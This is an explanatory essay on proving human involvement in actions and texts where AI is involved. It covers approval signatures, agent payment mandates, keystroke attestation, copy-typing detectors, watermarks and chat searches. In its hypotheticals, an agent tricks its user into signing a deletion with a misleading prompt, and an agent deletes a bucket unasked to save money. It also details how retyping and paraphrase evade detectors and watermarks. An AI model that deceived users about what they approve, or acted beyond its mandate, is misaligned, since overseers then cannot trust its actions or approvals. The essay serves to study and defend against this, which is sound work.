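A presence check tests whether a human was present at the moment of one signature. It is easy to confuse with a personhood credential, which shows that its holder is a real person who hasn't obtained another credential from the same issuer. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) named the idea in *Personhood credentials*. Such credentials would help against an operator who wants to pass off a thousand automated accounts as a thousand customers, because he would need a thousand people to lend him theirs.

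Porcelli's design shows how this could work without revealing anybody's identity. EU member states must offer their residents a digital wallet with official identity data. In the proposal, the wallet shows this data once to an issuer, which returns a limited number of tokens. The issuer signs the tokens blindly, so it can't see them when it signs or recognise them later. Alice's browser spends one token at each website, and the token shows the site only that some person with an identity document vouches for this browser.

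The token shows that a person vouches for the reader, but Porcelli says explicitly that it doesn't prove that the person is the one reading. He deliberately allows people to let a program act within their own quota. People can also rent out their tokens, as some users did with their keys at Idena, an earlier project that tested whether its users were human. A website whose publisher has proved that they are a person may still consist of pages that a machine wrote.

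A personhood credential would add no useful evidence about the missing bucket. Alice's employer already knows that she is a real person, and her agent could present her credential as easily as her access key.

### What you see is what you sign

Suppose the employer has done everything right, and Alice's security key requires a touch for each deletion. The next problem is whether she knew what the touch was for. In an ordinary WebAuthn login, the challenge is a random number, so the signature isn't tied to any action. The service can change that by computing the challenge as

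c = H(nonce ‖ "delete bucket logs").

An auditor can then recompute c and confirm that the signature belongs only to this deletion. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) uses a construction of this kind for approving agents' actions.

But the authenticator signs the challenge without displaying it. Even an authenticator with its own screen, such as a phone, normally shows only which website is asking. Alice relies on her laptop to show her what she is approving, and her agent may control what appears there. The agent could request the deletion and show her the message "Touch your security key to open the storage report". She touches the key, and the service receives a valid signature for the deletion.

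The missing requirement is that the signer must see exactly what the signature covers, which cryptographers call "what you see is what you sign". Kodathala and colleagues explain that this fails whenever somebody who benefits from a mismatch controls the display, and that agents usually control the chat window or terminal where they ask for approval. The remedy is for trustworthy software to show the person the request through a separate channel. For example, the storage service could send the request to an app on Alice's phone, which her agent can't reach, and the app could generate the text "Delete bucket logs" from the same data it then signs.

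EU standards set a similar rule for banks handling remote payments. The payer must see the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be tied to both, and changing either must invalidate the code. A payment has only a few details that matter, so they fit on a small screen, but a command that changes 300 lines of a configuration file is harder to display in a form that Alice can check.

### Payments with and without the human

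Protocols for shopping agents must handle purchases that nobody watches. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) distinguishes these from purchases the customer approves herself. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires an agent to have two signed authorisations, called mandates. The checkout mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy certain goods, and the payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. A hash ties both mandates to the shop's signed description of the order.

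If Alice is present, her agent fills the basket and passes it to a "trusted surface", a screen that shows her the exact order and obtains her signature. AP2 doesn't allow this component to use a language model, since the agent itself might be the attacker. If Alice won't be present, she signs "open" mandates on the trusted surface beforehand. These contain her conditions and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the final mandates with its own key and submits them with her open ones.

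| | Human present | Human not present |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice sees | One kettle from shop.example for $34 | Conditions, such as a kettle for at most $40 by Friday |
| Who signs the final mandates | Alice | The agent |
| What the shop checks | Her signature on this order | Her signature on the conditions, the agent's signature on the order, and whether the order meets the conditions |
| What the record supports in a dispute | Alice approved this kettle | Alice approved the conditions, and the agent's key approved this kettle |

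This is more informative than a log with two names, because the record shows whether the user approved the final action or only set its limits. In Alice's case, it would distinguish the deletion where she clicks "approve" from the one where the agent deletes the bucket to save money.

The label "human present" doesn't guarantee that a person approved the purchase. The core AP2 specification leaves it to the trusted surface to obtain informed consent, and doesn't prescribe a touch or a fingerprint. A shop may also accept Alice's approval without checking a key that belongs to her, if the agent's provider is on a list of trusted companies. AP2 permits one company to fill all the roles in a purchase. If the maker of Alice's agent also runs the trusted surface, the shop relies mainly on that company's word that she saw the order.

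In the unattended mode, an agent must not reuse an open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. Otherwise it could buy a kettle in each of five shops, and every order would satisfy Alice's conditions. A shop that sees only its own order can't tell whether the agent has followed this rule, so the mode depends on the agent to follow it.

*Agent Authenticator* applies the same idea to actions in general. A person signs a mandate that lists what the agent may do and which actions need fresh approval. They sign it with an ordinary passkey, using the mandate's hash as the challenge. When the agent acts, it signs a response in a format much like WebAuthn's, but with two different flags in place of "user present" and "user verified". The first means that the agent is acting within its mandate, and the second that a human approved this specific action. If the second flag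 is set, the response also carries the person's passkey signature over the details of the action, so an auditor can check the approval without relying on the agent's claim.

With this design and a display that her agent can't manipulate, the log could show that somebody used Alice's passkey to approve the deletion of this bucket, but not that she read the request. W3C defines consent as agreement that includes reading and understanding the prompt, but an authenticator can only detect the gesture. The timing of the gesture can sometimes show that she didn't read the request. If her phone displays 200 words and she touches the sensor half a second later, she hasn't read them. A touch after a minute doesn't prove that she has, because she may have been doing something else.

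## When a person relays model output

Suppose Alice has no agent. She asks a chatbot in her browser how to lower the storage bill, and it suggests a command that deletes the bucket "logs". She types the command into her terminal and touches her security key when the storage service asks her to confirm. Her own key signs the request, the log entry lists no agent, and the presence check correctly records that a person was at the device. An auditor would be wrong to conclude from this that no AI was involved.

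Nobody has stolen a key or manipulated a display, so better protection of keys and screens wouldn't change the entry.

### Degrees of relay

A person can pass on a model's work in ways other than copying a command word for word. The table lists four cases, starting with the one in which the model does the most. In all four, Alice makes the decision and her key signs the command, so the model can at most compose the command and send it.

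| What Alice does | Roles that the model or its software fills | What reaches the storage service from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a deletion that her agent proposes | Composing and sending | A request from the agent's software, which can add a marker |
| Copies the chatbot's command word for word | Composing | The exact words |
| Changes the command before she runs it | Part of the composing | Some of the words |
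| Takes the chatbot's advice and writes the command herself | None | Nothing |

The model can do a lot of damage without filling any of these roles. If the chatbot wrongly tells Alice that nobody has opened the bucket since March, and she writes the deletion command herself, the chatbot's mistake has caused the loss.

People often edit model output, at least when it is code. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026) traced what happened to AI suggestions in two public datasets. Writers who worked with GPT-3 kept 92.8% of the characters it inserted. Programmers left intact only 13.7% of the code suggestions they had accepted and discarded 62.2%, and none of the passages they copied from a chat window survived intact. The participants were doing short tasks for researchers, so engineers at work may behave differently. But an auditor who searched Alice's code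 for exact copies of model output would probably miss much of the model's contribution.

### Witnessd's jitter seal

The most elaborate attempt to close this gap records how a text came about. Condrey (2026), in *Witnessd*, proposes a "jitter seal", which ties a document to the keystrokes that produced it:

1. The writing software holds a secret S for the session.
2. When Alice presses a key, the software counts the keystroke and hashes the document as it stands. It also notes the time, the rough area of the keyboard and the length of the pause before the keystroke.
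3. It combines these values and the previous delay with S in a keyed hash, and turns the result into a new delay of 0.5 to 3 thousandths of a second.
4. It holds the keystroke back by that amount, which is too short for Alice to notice, and adds the delay to a hash-chained record.
5. A verifier who knows S can later recompute every delay.

In symbols, the delay for keystroke number i, in millionths of a second, is

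Jᵢ = 500 + (HMAC(S, i, Hᵢ, tᵢ, Zᵢ, Bᵢ, Jᵢ₋₁) mod 2,500),

where HMAC is the keyed hash, Hᵢ the hash of the document, tᵢ the time, Zᵢ the keyboard areas of this key and the last, and Bᵢ the pause, rounded to steps of 50 milliseconds. If somebody changes an earlier version of the document or the order of the keystrokes, the recomputed delays no longer match.

A forger without S would have to guess each delay from 2,500 possible values. For 50 keystrokes, the chance of guessing them all is about 10⁻¹⁷⁰. In Condrey's tests, all 1,000 genuine records passed and all 30,000 forgeries failed.

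The seal works only if S stays secret, because anyone who has S can compute correct delays for keystrokes that never happened. The verifier needs S too, and Alice's own computer holds it while she types, which is a problem if she is the person under suspicion. Condrey concedes that somebody who controls the core of the operating system can read S and forge a record, so he adds timestamps from outside services and a check that each keystroke came from a physical keyboard. These layers are meant to force anyone who disputes a record to allege something specific that others can test, such as that an intruder controlled the machine between 14:00 and 14:47. He doesn't claim that they make forgery impossible.

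Even if every layer works, the record shows only that somebody typed the document. Condrey writes, "A human who types AI output produces valid evidence." For example, Alice could type the chatbot's command with Witnessd running and get a valid seal.

### A version that hides the typing

Keystroke records also reveal a lot about the person who typed. They can give clues to neurological illness, stress or tiredness, and can identify the same writer in different documents. Condrey (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation*, proposes to keep them secret. About every 30 seconds, the writer's computer proves four things without revealing the data behind them:

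- It has carried out a chain of calculations that takes a minimum amount of time.
- Twelve measurements of the typing lie within the normal human range.
- The times are in the right order.
- The hash of the text belongs to this session.

The proofs for an hour of writing took 23.4 seconds to produce on an Apple M3 chip, and checking a proof took 8.2 milliseconds. The proofs don't show who typed, although a writer can add an ordinary signature.

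Condrey presents this as proof that a human wrote the text, but normal typing measurements show only that a human typed it. To catch copying, he adds a test based on revisions, since authors delete and rearrange what they have written, whereas copyists mostly correct typing errors. At the threshold he examines, the test rejects 4.1% of authors and accepts 6.3% of copyists. Part of the test runs outside the zero-knowledge proof, so the writer must disclose some statistics about her edits.

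Suppose 1,000 people submit texts, and 100 of them have retyped a model's work. At these rates the test would catch about 94 of those 100, but it would also reject about 37 of the 900 people who wrote their own, so 28% of the rejections would be wrong.

The rates themselves are uncertain. Condrey simulated the attackers, and the paper reports 143 writers in the dataset behind the threshold. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) reports only 10 in a dataset of the same name. The system also has no good way to handle texts that mix a person's own sentences with a model's. It was designed for long writing sessions, and Alice would finish typing "delete bucket logs" within a few seconds, before the first 30-second checkpoint.

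### The copy-typing study

The most direct criticism of this kind of evidence comes from the same author, David Condrey, who works for Writerslogic, a developer of software for recording the writing process. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (Condrey, January 2026) examines detectors that use only the timing of keystrokes. Condrey has a commercial interest in the result, because his criticism leaves room for systems like his own, which also tie the typing to the content. But the Witnessd paper acknowledges the same weakness.

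These detectors rely mainly on the coefficient of variation of the pauses between keystrokes, which Li applied to posting times on Moltbook. This coefficient averages about 0.99 for people and 0.15 for programs that insert text automatically. A threshold of 0.269 separated the two groups perfectly in Condrey's data.

He then applied this threshold to 34 sessions in which people had retyped essays written by a language model. All 34 passed as human. When he added two other datasets of people copying text, all 879 sessions in the combined set passed. The study describes only the original 34 as involving AI text. It also reports that programs imitating human typing got past the same detectors almost every time.

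Condrey writes that the technology "detects bots, not ghostwriters." Its threshold separates people from programs, and people had typed all 879 texts, so the result for copyists is not very surprising.

A better test is whether composing and copying look different from each other. Condrey measures this with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. For fixed phrases, d was 1.28, a large difference. For the AI-written essays it was only 0.14. If the values follow a bell curve, the lowest error rate a detector could achieve with this one measure is

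error = Φ(−d/2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This gives 26.1% for the fixed phrases and 47.2% for the essays, where tossing a coin would give 50%. The essay figure comes from 34 copied and 37 composed sessions, however. If one treats the sessions as independent, the margin of error on d is nearly 0.5 in either direction, so a moderate difference is still possible.

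Condrey also proves that, under certain assumptions, timing contains no information at all about where a text came from:

I(f(τ); origin | s, M) = 0.

Here τ is the timing of the keystrokes, f is any measurement computed from it, s is the sequence of characters, and M describes how this person types. I stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof assumes that:

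1. The detector sees only the timing.
2. For a given person and text, the timing follows the same pattern whether she composes or copies.
3. The copyist types the same characters that an author would have typed.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from the second assumption, that the timing doesn't depend on the origin. Condrey acknowledges that this assumption is an idealisation, since people pause longer when they compose. The third assumption often fails too, because an author's keystrokes include false starts that she later deletes.

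### Evidence that copying leaves traces

Detectors that use more than one measure have done much better. Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, collected 500 argumentative essays and had other people retype them. Their best model used 65 measures of pauses, bursts and revisions, and classified 297 of 300 test essays correctly. On average, the original writers inserted 308 characters into text they had already typed and deleted 115 words, while copyists inserted 11 characters and deleted 17 words.

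But these copyists had instructions to reproduce the essays exactly, and no reason to hide what they were doing. Someone who wants to pass as the author can pause and make unnecessary corrections.

At least one earlier study of detectors covered copying by hand, although Condrey says none did. *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset collected to study such copying, which includes Condrey's 34 sessions. Mehta and colleagues also had 90 people answer questions by rewording a model's text as they typed. F1, which combines the share of copied texts that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, ranged from 64% to 96% on writers and texts that were new to the detector. A score near the low end would be a poor basis for accusing anyone.

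In his paper on cognitive signatures, Condrey argues that some timing evidence survives copying. Authors tend to pause before difficult passages because they are still working them out, whereas a copyist's speed depends mostly on typing skill. He reports a correlation between pauses and difficulty of 0.35 to 0.55 for authors and below 0.15 for copyists. A detector based on seven measures, including an approximation of this correlation, ranked a genuine session above a fake one 83% of the time. He concedes that somebody who memorised a text and rehearsed suitable pauses could pass, but estimates that preparing 1,500 words would take 30 to 60 minutes, about as long as writing them.

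For essays, that may be enough of a deterrent. A deletion command has no difficult passages, and Alice could memorise it at a glance.

### The general argument

The problem isn't limited to keystrokes. Let v be everything a verifier observes about an action, and let m be the marker. The argument has three premises:

1. The verifier observes only what Alice does, such as her keystrokes, her touch and her signed request.
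2. She is as likely to do exactly these things when the words come from a model as when they are her own: P(v | model) = P(v | Alice).
3. Something computes the marker from these observations: m = g(v), where g may involve secret keys, random numbers and sealed hardware.

It follows that

P(m | model) = P(m | Alice).

The system is as likely to attach a given marker to commands Alice copies from a model as to commands she writes herself. If 30% of the commands that people type at her company come from chatbots, then 30% of the typed commands marked "human" do too, however strong the cryptography is.

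The third premise is hard to deny, because a device that took anything else into account would be observing more than v. The second is rarely exactly true, but the argument still works if it is approximately true. Suppose the probability of any set of observations differs by at most ε between the two cases. Then a test that flags 1% of Alice's own texts can flag at most 1% + ε of those she copied. ε is probably tiny for an 18-character command, but it may be large for a long essay unless the copyist makes an effort to reduce it.

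(The model that repeats a text Alice dictated is the same problem in reverse.)

That leaves the first premise. An auditor can escape the conclusion by looking at something other than Alice's actions, and there are four main candidates:

| Evidence | A short command copied by hand | A long text copied by hand | A reworded text | Advice | What other people may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | No | Yes, if the model adds one | Sometimes | No | Little, unless the mark identifies the user |
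| Provider's stored chats | Only with the account and the time | Yes | Sometimes | Only if somebody reads the chat | Private conversations |
| Monitoring of Alice's computer | If the chat was on that computer | If the chat was on that computer | If the chat was on that computer | If the chat was on that computer | Nearly everything she does there |
| Revision history | No | Often, unless she fakes revisions | Unreliably | No | Drafts and deleted passages |

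### Watermarks in the words

Typing a text out by hand doesn't remove a provider's watermark, because the pattern is in the words themselves. One widely used design, which *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) summarises, divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and makes the model slightly prefer green ones. A detector that knows the division counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green and a text of n tokens contains G green ones, the score is

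z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4).

A text of 200 tokens with 130 green ones scores 4.2, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts. A four-token command scores at most 2, when all four tokens are green, and that happens by chance once in 16 commands. So a watermark could provide good evidence that a model wrote a two-page report, but hardly any that it wrote a command to delete a bucket.

The model also has little choice of words when it writes a command. If the service accepts only "delete", the model has to write "delete", whatever colour the watermark assigns to that word. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) found a similar limit when a model rewrote existing texts to add a watermark. The method worked well on books and Wikipedia articles but less well on code, which has to keep working after the change.

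Watermarks in longer texts survive light editing fairly well. *ByteMark* (2026) deleted about 15% of the words at random, or inserted the same share of random tokens. Four of the five methods it tested still ranked a watermarked text above a human one more than 95% of the time. But it warns that a detector set up for unedited texts may miss many edited ones, so users might have to adjust the threshold.

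Rewording does more damage to the watermark. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a second model paraphrased watermarked texts while largely preserving their meaning, and the detector then recognised only 34.9% of those from one model and 57.0% of those from another. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tested paraphrasing and translation into Chinese and back. Both weakened the watermark, though longer texts made up for some of the loss. *PASA* (2026) ties the watermark to the meaning of the text instead of individual tokens, and it withstood paraphrasing better than the other methods in its tests. Two methods designed to survive editing detected only 11.5% and 13.5% of the texts after heavy reordering, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

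An auditor would learn more from a watermark that identified the conversation as well as the model. A 32-bit message could distinguish about four billion conversations. But *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) found that almost no messages of this length could be read in full after somebody changed 10% of the words. Such a watermark would also threaten privacy, because anyone who could read it might trace an anonymous text to a user's account.

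Most of these tests used programs to change the text, but Alice would more likely reword it by hand. *Look It Up* (2026), which deals with short texts, explicitly excludes rewriting by hand. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* also cites a proof that no strong watermark can survive unlimited rewriting.

Even when a watermark survives, it doesn't show how Alice used the model. Davalos and Zhang point out that text somebody pasted in and lightly edited carries the same mark as text written in genuine collaboration with the model.

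### Searching stored conversations

If the chatbot's provider keeps its conversations, it could search them for the command. Matching the words alone would prove little, because many people ask how to delete a bucket, and "logs" is a common name. A useful match would also include the account and the time. If Alice's account received exactly this command at 11:54 and she ran it at 11:58, the chatbot is the likely source. She might still have known the command already, or typed it into the chat first and asked whether it was correct. Somebody therefore has to read the surrounding conversation and distinguish what the model wrote from what Alice wrote.

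A stored conversation can also show that Alice acted on advice, which a watermark cannot do. If the chatbot told her that nobody used the bucket, an investigator can find that statement even though none of its words appear in her command. The investigator would have to read the chat, however, because a search for the command would find nothing.

As with Bob's text, an empty search result is weak evidence that no model was involved. Alice may also have used a private account that nobody connects with her.

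How much privacy people lose when chatbot conversations are searched depends on who can search what. If Alice's employer supplies the chatbot, the employer can tell staff in advance that it keeps their conversations, and can open only those from the hour before a disputed action. A public service would have to keep the conversations of all its users in case somebody asked about one of them. It could reveal less by storing hashes of short runs of words instead of the full text. But a search of the hashes would find only passages that Alice had left unchanged, and anyone with access to the hashes could still test whether a particular sentence had appeared in somebody's chat.

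### Watching the device or the drafts

Software on Alice's laptop could record that she had a chat window open and copied a command from it. It could also capture the screen, which would show the command even if she typed it herself. This monitoring would cover all four degrees of relay, including advice, if she used the chatbot on that laptop.

If Alice reads the command from her phone, the laptop records only typing. Condrey gives the example of a student who copies from a phone beneath the desk during an exam. Software that locks down the student's computer can't prevent this. He suggests that eye-tracking might help, because authors reread their own text while copyists keep looking at a source, but he leaves open whether this works with a hidden phone or a memorised paragraph. Each added check requires watching more of the person. Even screen recordings would show Alice's employer her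 private messages and passwords, which seems far too intrusive just to learn where she got a routine command.

Revision histories are less intrusive because they cover only the document. Davalos and Zhang tested whether these histories reveal "wholesale delegation", in which someone pastes nearly all of a text and makes a few cosmetic changes. No public dataset contained this behaviour, so they simulated it. Their classifier detected almost all the simulated cases and wrongly flagged only one of 1,447 real writing sessions and one of 219 programming sessions. It often could not tell ordinary collaboration with an AI from work with little or no AI.

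The near-perfect result depends partly on the simulation, which defined delegation as a large block of text arriving at once. When the simulated writers pasted the text in smaller pieces, the classifier caught 82.5% of them. Davalos and Zhang acknowledge that someone who retyped the text at a natural pace could evade a detector that uses only timing. A large block can also have an innocent explanation, such as dictation or a draft from another program.

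*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) describes such records as most promising in computer-based and supervised exams, where the software can log every step. They are much less useful in a terminal, because Alice's command has no drafts. If she had spent an afternoon writing a 300-line cleanup script, its revision history might help.

Davalos and Zhang propose four rules for using such histories with students. Teachers should say beforehand what the software records, show students the same timeline they see themselves, treat a flag as a reason to talk and never as a verdict, and measure false alarms for different groups of students before they start. These rules would be sensible for employers too, because somebody can lose a job over a false accusation.

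Condrey also suggests interrupting writers with questions about their text. The storage service could similarly ask Alice why nobody needs the bucket any more. She could get the answer from the chatbot too, but the question might make her check whether anyone still needs it, which matters more to the owner of the files than who composed the command.

### Signed declarations of AI use

Alice knows where the command came from, so her employer can also simply ask her. Before a deletion, the storage service could show a short form and include her answers in the data she signs:

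```
action:            delete bucket "logs"
command:           suggested by an AI model, unchanged
reason:            suggested by an AI model
checked by me:     contents, date of last access
signed:            Alice
```

This covers every degree of relay, including advice, without requiring anyone to monitor her screen or read her chats. It also has separate questions about composing and deciding, because somebody who corrected a spelling mistake and somebody who ran a script she didn't understand would give the same answer to a single question such as "Did you use AI?"

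If only Alice can use her key, the signature makes it hard for her to deny later that she gave the answers, though it doesn't make them true. Her employer can then hold her responsible under her contract for a false statement, and a customer who relied on the statement may have a claim against the company. A declaration therefore relies on liability, as the "Signed-off-by" line does in the Linux kernel.

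Liability deters lying only if the truth sometimes comes out. Let g be what Alice gains by hiding that she used a model, p the chance that somebody finds out, and L what it then costs her. If she cares only about money, lying pays when

g > p · L.

Suppose Alice would pay $100 to avoid the extra review that follows an honest answer (g), and a lie has a 2% chance of being discovered (p). The penalty would have to exceed $5,000 to deter her. A search of company chat accounts after serious incidents would raise p, so a smaller penalty would be enough. Her employer can also reduce g by making a quick second look at the command the only consequence of admitting AI use. A reprimand would give her a reason to write "composed by me" and type the command herself.

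Some false answers will be honest mistakes. Alice may have learned the command from a chatbot in spring and used it from memory in autumn. She may also stop reading the form after the fortieth deletion of the day and leave the previous answers in place. The employer could avoid some of these mistakes by asking only about actions that are hard to undo. It could also drop the question about origin and have her sign that she has checked the bucket's contents and takes responsibility for deleting it. That statement would mean the same whoever composed the command, but the auditor wouldn't learn whether an AI had composed it.
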